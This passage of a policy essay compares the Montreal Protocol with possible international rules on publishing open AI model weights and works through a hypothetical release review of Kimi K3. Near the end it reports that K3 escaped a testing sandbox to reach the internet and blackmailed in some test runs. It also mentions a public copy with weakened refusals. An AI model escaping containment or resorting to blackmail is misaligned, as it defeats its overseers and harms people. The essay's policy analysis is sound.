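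Several smaller provisions support these bans. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. Parties may not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting CFC production equipment to non-parties. A country that hasn't joined can still trade freely if it shows it complies with the controls, which makes the bans harder to dismiss as a punishment for staying out.

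The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, partly because customs officers could not tell which goods to stop. Software written with the help of a banned model would raise the same problem.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time and money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. Rich countries set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching, and China and India joined the protocol only after the parties agreed to create the fund in 1990. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and the parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Under Article 5, a developing country that can't meet its obligations because the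 money or technology hasn't arrived can report this to the secretariat. The parties must then consider the case, and the non-compliance procedure is suspended until they do.

The most useful provision for a fast-moving technology is the adjustment procedure in Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol. Once the treaty covers a chemical, the parties can tighten its limits without ratifying the change. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed this to a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996 for rich countries.

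An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can't add a new chemical. That requires an amendment, which each country must ratify, as happened with HFCs after 2016. An equivalent treaty for model weights would fix the kinds of danger it covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and let the parties adjust the test thresholds for each. Under the Montreal Protocol, proposals must reach the parties six months before a meeting, so even an adjustment takes about a year, or two to three frontier lags. That is too slow for decisions about particular models but could be fast enough for changing thresholds.

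The industry also made agreement easier. A small number of companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1987, many uses still had no good substitute. DuPont had shelved much of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. The prospect of controls changed that, and in 1988 the company promised to stop making CFCs. It could then sell patented substitutes at higher prices to customers who had no cheaper option.

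Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to the encyclopaedia article *Montreal Protocol*, the ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

### How air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. By 2010 the parties had banned nearly all production, and the amount in the atmosphere was falling. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012.

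They could infer emissions from the atmosphere by running the mass balance backwards:

E = dM/dt + kM

The atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11. About one part in 52 breaks down each year, which is roughly 104,000 tonnes. If the stock falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 54,000. Old foam and refrigerators could account for most of this. If the yearly fall then shrinks to 37,000 tonnes, emissions have risen to 67,000. After allowing for changes in winds, the team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, which suggested unreported new production.

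The measurements suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China had earlier received $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC industry. Its government inspected factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some of the operators. Papers published in 2021 showed that by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

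The scientists could detect the emissions without permission to enter a factory, because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere. They were also lucky to have monitoring stations downwind, since large parts of the world have none nearby. Even so, the violation went on for about six years before anyone reported it.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The judgements in the table are inferences.

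| What helped with CFCs | Does it hold for open weights? |
|---|---|
| A few companies made most of the product | Yes for now, but the number could grow quickly |
| Partial participation still reduced the harm | Hardly, since one release supplies everyone |
| Countries outside the treaty lost trade | Only through chips and markets, because people can download the file anywhere |
| Companies could profit from substitutes | Partly, through hosted models |
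| Poorer countries could comply later | Only if they have no capable developers |
| Anyone could measure violations from a distance | Publication is visible, but preparation and private copies are not |

The small number of developers is the most encouraging condition. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of 59 significant models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most of the developers that matter today, whereas 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The agreement would need more members to keep that coverage for long, because training a capable model keeps getting cheaper.

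US chip export controls are the closest equivalent to Montreal's trade bans. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. But a country could escape Montreal's trade bans by joining the treaty, whereas the chip controls are meant to slow China's whole AI industry, so China would not get more chips by restricting its open releases. To make the controls work like Article 4, the United States would have to loosen them for countries that carried out credible reviews, and many in Washington would oppose that.

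The controls may even encourage open releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve users while also training their next models. If a company publishes its weights, others run the model on their own hardware. The leverage is also shrinking. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it came out this spring.

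DuPont could earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. Some AI companies have a similar alternative in hosted models, but they often use free weights to attract customers. Sharma describes Alibaba's Qwen as a way to bring business to the company's cloud service, and reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has tripled since it published Kimi K3. Such a developer loses money if it has to keep its best weights private, unless its competitors must do the same. It therefore has a reason to prefer an agreement that covers everyone over a national rule, much as American CFC makers came to favour international controls once domestic ones looked likely.

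Governments have their own reasons to want weights released. Webster lists several for China: attention for its start-ups, goodwill from people who build on its technology, and pressure on the prices of American companies that keep even their older models closed. No government in 1987 expected CFC emissions to earn it goodwill abroad. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol also lost customers. An agreement on weights could have the opposite effect, because a country that stayed out could attract users from the countries that joined.

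Montreal's grace period would also work badly for model weights. A developing country that kept using small amounts of CFCs for ten years did little damage. But if a country's developers could publish dangerous weights for even one year, other countries' restraint would achieve little. Extra time would be harmless only for duties that don't affect publication, such as setting up a system for reporting incidents.

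If a developer broke an agreement by publishing weights, other governments would know within hours, but that would already be too late to stop the weights from spreading. Authorities took six years to discover illegal CFC-11 production, yet they could still shut the factories. A government could also deny responsibility for a release, since a thief or an anonymous employee could have posted the file.

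Monitors would therefore have to watch what happens before publication, when the signals are weak. By the earlier estimate, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, so 10,000 chips could do them in a month. They would draw about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use, and nobody could tell from outside whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Copies that people already hold leave no signal. Inspectors could compare chip purchases and electricity records with what developers had declared, but they would need governments to let them in, whereas the CFC-11 scientists did not need permission.

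### China between openness and control

In a speech in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk, because Xi went on to call for security and "controllability" and ended by urging better measures against loss of control. Chinese regulations on generative AI likewise give equal emphasis to development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

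China could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already monitors online life closely and the best models need expensive hardware. If he is right, a serious cyberattack that used a Chinese open model against Chinese companies might do more to bring about an international rule than any American proposal, though that model's weights would already be public.

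On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Other technologies would be restricted but exportable. AsiaOne explains that the controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs.

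The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry also gave misuse as a reason for the controls, mentioning systems that could write and modify malicious software by themselves. The consultation closed on November 15, and exporters must register certain transfers until final rules take effect.

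The registration already applies to open weights. On October 22 an account linked to China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). China therefore seems to have an official step before an open release, which the United States lacks. This step exists mainly to keep valuable technology under national control, and no published account indicates that officials test what a model could do in an attacker's hands. But a government that already requires companies to register before publishing could add such a test more easily than one starting from nothing. A stricter system is possible, since Reuters reported in July that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limits on overseas access to the most advanced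 models.

American rules share a drawback of the open-source exemption. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights. A developer might therefore need a licence to send such a model to one foreign company, but not to publish it for anyone to download. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

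### The American debate on export controls

By September 2026, according to Sharma, the Trump administration was considering several measures against Chinese open models. These included putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before selling the company American technology, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were "on the table". MacCarthy traces the proposals to complaints that Chinese developers had trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

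An Entity List designation could make Moonshot's next model harder to train, but people could still download Kimi K3. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has passed works through government purchasing.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and cause unintended harm, and should keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that chip controls gain time, but warns that restricting American open releases would not slow China and would lead developers around the world to use Chinese models.

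That warning is sound for a permanent, one-sided ban but much weaker for a 60-day review, which would leave American companies free to publish everything that passed. It also assumes that China will keep publishing without limits. An article in Lawfare rejects the claim that the United States shouldn't regulate AI because China won't, and the registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax is some evidence that China will regulate when it thinks it is in its interest.

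Hedlin makes a cleverer case for American open models. If the United States and China both publish frontier weights, each gives up something comparable by accepting a limit. If only China does, an American proposal to restrict open weights looks like an attempt to hold back a competitor. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. He also suggests sharing safety methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

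The point about symmetry fits the history of CFCs, because the American delegation could offer cuts by its own large industry. But the plan depends on safeguards that outsiders can't cheaply remove, and no tested method has yet provided them. Until that changes, paying for more frontier open models would increase the danger the agreement is meant to limit. A government could reduce this problem by refusing to pay for any model that failed a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

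AsiaOne reports that the two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. None of these measures limits what a developer may publish. But either government could use the channel to warn the other that a model due for release had failed a test, and an agreement modelled on Article 3 would need them to exchange such warnings.

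### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments will never train a frontier model, and Just Security expects many of them to adapt open models to local languages and laws. Malaysian officials have described Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", according to Sharma, and cost matters too. The developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models use both American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country.

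Sharma relates this caution to experience with telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network, without requiring the economic reforms that Western lenders wanted. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

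Users of a downloaded model are freer than users of a network, but Sharma argues that they still depend on the supplier for the next model, and often for chips, cloud services and training. Malaysia had little room to act independently. In 2025, it announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

An agreement between the United States and China would give those two governments even more control over the next model. Other countries could fairly object that a hospital in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur needs protection against hackers as much as one in Chicago, but would probably be left out of a defender-first window run from California. They would also have reason to suspect that the two governments were protecting their own companies' sales.

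These countries would lose less than they would have lost from a ban on CFCs without the Multilateral Fund. They would keep every older model and wait only for the newest. If a new model passed its review, the wait would be about 60 days. If it failed, they would need another way to get its benefits, and the fund is a useful precedent for providing one. A budget equal to the fund's current $965 million over three years would buy nearly 5,000 sets of the $200,000 hardware that can run a model like Llama 3.1 405B. It could also pay for regional centres that kept secure copies of restricted models for defenders.

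Even with funding, countries would still have to agree on who sets the thresholds. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule required a majority among developing countries as well as among the others, so neither group could tighten the limits without the other. A similar rule for model weights would let countries without frontier developers block a threshold they thought existed to protect incumbents. They could also block one that the evidence supported, and because open models trail the frontier by only a few months, a year of deadlock would give them time to reach the capabilities the threshold was meant to cover.

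## A worked review of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. No regulator had to approve the release. The case suits a hypothetical review because Moonshot gave the release date in advance and two government institutes tested the model between the announcement and the release. The review assumes a regulator with authority over Moonshot, so in practice China would have to have adopted the rule or joined an agreement containing it. The four decisions are inferences from how the chemical regimes work.

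### The release

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced hosted access on the first day and promised the weights by July 27. In the post, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 of these networks. The model uses 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time.

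Moonshot released the weights on schedule. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download was 1.56 terabytes and that seven companies were already selling access to the model, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日*, anyone may use K3 for internal work or build it into a product. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. This clause protects Moonshot's income from large cloud companies but does nothing to prevent misuse.

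Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 to customers and has published no minimum, according to Northflank (2026). A single user can run it on fewer. *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with vLLM's software, lists a configuration with two servers of Nvidia H200 chips. On July 28, the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips, which rent for $64 an hour in total.

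People have since built on the weights. SHSLab's *Kimi K3 Abliterated* is a public version with weakened refusals. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot announced the model on October 24, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that its weights were public too.

### What the two institutes measured

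AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint results on July 23, four days before the weights came out, and updated them in August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, both on hacking.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The top level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used to test earlier open models.

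| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is the source for the US models' average ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's failure to reach code execution. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it to and first gives it access to the network. They add that the simulated network has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

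The right-hand column is only partly reassuring. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capability, and the public cannot use the models in that state. In July, an ordinary criminal's alternative to K3 was GLM-5.2, and K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average.

One success in ten runs also leaves K3's true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, although on a real network the failures might alert somebody.

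The testing was also narrower than a release review would need. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their assessment has no results for biology or for a version retrained to be dangerous.

### The review file

K3 would probably have needed review under a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The usual formula counts only a mixture-of-experts model's active weights, so K3's main training run passes 10²⁵ if it used more than about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It would need about 160 trillion to pass 10²⁶, which is California's threshold. Later training adds to the total, but K3 could easily have stayed below that threshold despite being the strongest open model of the summer.

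The last column of the table shows whether a reviewer could have had the information before the weights came out.

| Entry | Finding | Status | Ready by July 27? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably above 10²⁵ operations | Estimated | Yes |
| Hacking ability as released | Best open model on two tests, far below the best closed ones | Measured | Yes |
| Hacking ability after hostile retraining | None | Missing | No |
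| Biological knowledge | 88.9% on a multiple-choice proxy | Measured | No |
| Help to a novice with a biological attack | None | Missing | No |
| Safeguards | Did not stop the hacking tests | Measured | Yes |
| Cost of removing refusals | None | Missing | No |
| Running cost | $64 an hour on rented chips | Measured | One day late |
| Substitutes for hacking | GLM-5.2, which is weaker | Measured | Yes |
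| Time until a rival publishes an equal | About two months | Estimated | No |
| Benefits | Near-frontier scores on coding and office work | Measured, but not their value to users | Yes |
| Attackers whom only publication would enable | None | Missing | No |

Moonshot supplied little of the safety evidence. Its model card reports 45 benchmarks, none of which is a safety test. One internal coding benchmark includes some security tasks, but the card does not report their scores separately.

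The biology figure comes from *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which appeared two weeks after the weights. Agarwal tested K3 on 1,273 questions from a set used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. K3 scored 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 85.0% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Since a model that old came within four points of K3, the questions are probably too easy to separate today's models, and the score is very weak evidence of whether K3 could help a novice in a laboratory.

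Agarwal also compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the published weights on another company's machines. On the published weights, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and 4% of harmless ones. On Moonshot's service, it seemed to refuse 70% of harmless requests because a filter outside the model returned empty answers. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on the published weights.

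The second set-up also had K3's step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may explain part of the gap. The auditor is small, and Moonshot had not yet replied to its findings. The gap is still large enough to matter for a review. Officials who test only the hosted version before release may be measuring the effect of a filter that is not included in the download.

Running cost is one of the better-supported entries in this review. Moonshot already ships K3 at about 4 bits per weight, so outsiders have less room to cut the cost by compressing it. But a full day on Hyperstack's set-up costs only $1,536, which a single serious project could afford. Commey cites K3 as a case where people have access only once they have both the file and the hardware to run it. Hyperstack's experiment suggests that anybody with a credit card and some technical skill could get both in about a day.

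The benefits are real but harder to value. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, Moonshot AI reports 42% for K3 and 13% for GLM-5.2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute for closed models. K3 appealed to users because they could run and change it themselves.

Hosted access was also scarce. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Keeping K3 on Moonshot's servers would therefore have shut out many paying customers. Moonshot could instead have licensed the model privately to a few other hosts, but it could then have leaked from more places.

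The case that defenders in particular needed K3 is weaker. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on defensive security work. In the first stage, models had to find a relevant report about a threat and explain its relevance. K3 scored 0.86 on that stage, while Qwen3.8-27B, which has about a hundredth as many weights, scored 0.93. Other defensive tasks may favour the larger model.

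### Four decisions

| Rule | Likely outcome | When | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA-style, agency must show risk | Publication | July 27, as planned | Proof that a retrained K3 makes severe harm much easier |
| REACH-style, data first | Delay, then publication | August 6 at the earliest, more likely mid-September | A bad result from the retraining test, if an official reads it in time |
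| Stockholm-style committee | Perhaps a listing | About January 2031 | An existing limit on the whole class of models |
| Montreal-style, with China a member | Depends on the agreed limit | As early as July 23 | More runs of the cyber range |
| Montreal-style, with China outside | Publication, then trade measures | July 27 | How badly Moonshot needs foreign chips |

An agency in the EPA's position before 2016 would have lost in court. It could have shown that K3 was the best open model at hacking and that its safeguards did nothing to stop the testers. Moonshot would have answered that K3 failed to take over a single browser in 41 attempts and that GLM-5.2 was already public. A court that followed the asbestos judges would also have asked why a warning to network operators would not have been enough.

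There was too little time to go to court in any case. The institutes published on a Thursday and Moonshot released the weights the following Monday, which left one full working day. A strong finding about biology could have won the case on the merits, but nobody had run the test. Under the standard that Congress adopted for new chemicals in 2016, the same gaps in the evidence would have required the agency to restrict the release until it had better data.

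Under a REACH-style rule, Moonshot could not have published on July 27 because its file was incomplete. REACH allows three weeks to check that a file is complete. If Moonshot had finished all the tests before the announcement on July 16 and submitted them that day, it could have published on August 6, ten days later than July 27. If it had started a hostile-retraining test on July 16 and needed six weeks, which is only a guess, the check would have ended on September 17.

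This delay would have produced the most important missing entry in the file. But because the REACH check doesn't assess data quality, Moonshot could have met the rule with a half-hearted test, or with a thorough one whose alarming result no official read until later. A review that examined the evidence would have taken a few more weeks and might have led to a different decision. Publication after a delay looks reasonable based only on what was known about hacking, since K3 was a moderate step beyond GLM-5.2. The biology entries contain too little evidence to support a decision either way.

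A Stockholm-style committee would probably have accepted a proposal to consider K3, because the model is persistent and can travel anywhere, and the treaty's screening criteria for harm are loose. The later stages would have taken until about January 2031 even if every meeting were ideally timed, but Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3. No discovery about K3 would have made the committee fast enough. The committee could have mattered only if the parties had already set a limit for all models of a certain ability and left each government to apply it.

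A Montreal-style agreement would have set such limits in advance. If China had been a member and both institutes had done the testing, the result could have come on July 23, within the eleven days. The outcome would then have depended on the limit the parties had chosen. If they had agreed to hold back any model that completes The Last Ones in at least half of its runs, K3 would have passed, because a model with a 50% success rate would manage at most one success in ten runs only about 1% of the time. With a limit of one run in five, that chance is 38%, so the testers would have needed more than ten runs to decide. If the limit had been any success at all, K3 would have failed.

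If China had stayed outside, Moonshot would have published on July 27. The members could then have stopped the companies under their control from selling access to K3, but they couldn't have removed the downloads. Chips would have given them more leverage before the release. Moonshot AI wrote that the computing power it used to train K3 was far from plentiful, and the closed subscriptions also suggest a shortage. Moonshot might therefore have accepted a few weeks of testing in return for legal access to more chips. The members would have had less leverage if Moonshot could get the chips without such a deal. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips despite the export controls.

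### What has come to light since July

There is little public evidence of misuse. In early August, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) reported that K3 had gained access to the internet during a security test. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (OECD, 2026) records no direct harm from the incident. The version with weakened refusals had 195 recorded downloads in a month, and nobody has independently evaluated it. Neither fact is very informative. A serious attacker needs only one download, and a model that large would attract few casual users anyway.

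K3.1 Pro provides better evidence. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed data related to hacking from the model's training material. The filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The filtered model still did better than K3.

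K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so K3's weights could evidently support more hacking ability than the model showed in July. The institutes' scores therefore measured one version and did not set an upper limit on what further training could produce. This does not show that criminals could do the same cheaply, since an outsider would need a great deal of computing power and suitable data to repeat what Moonshot did.

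The Decoder offers an explanation that supports the same conclusion. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. A model trained on them could match the best models at ordinary programming but lag at attacks. The accusation is unproven. If it is true, K3 is weak at attacks because its training data had few examples of them, and somebody else could add more.

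This would have been relevant to the decision, and a reviewer could have learned some of it in July by ordering a retraining test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. As with GLM-5.3, the lack of known attacks can only inform decisions about later models.

Later events also give a rough idea of how much a delay would have helped. By about September, the public had access to stronger hacking abilities through GLM-5.3. Holding K3 back until mid-September would have covered most of the period in which it was the most capable hacking model anyone could download. The delay would have helped defenders only if they had used those weeks to install fixes.

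Moonshot took more care with the next release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing the model's hacking ability unusual for a product launch, though outsiders could not check the figures until the weights came out, again about eleven days later. Baptista quotes the company as saying that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a very weak safety limit. K3 would have met it easily because it was far behind the best closed models, and almost any open model would meet it as long as open developers trail the frontier. A limit based on what the public can already download would have been a harder test for Moonshot in July.
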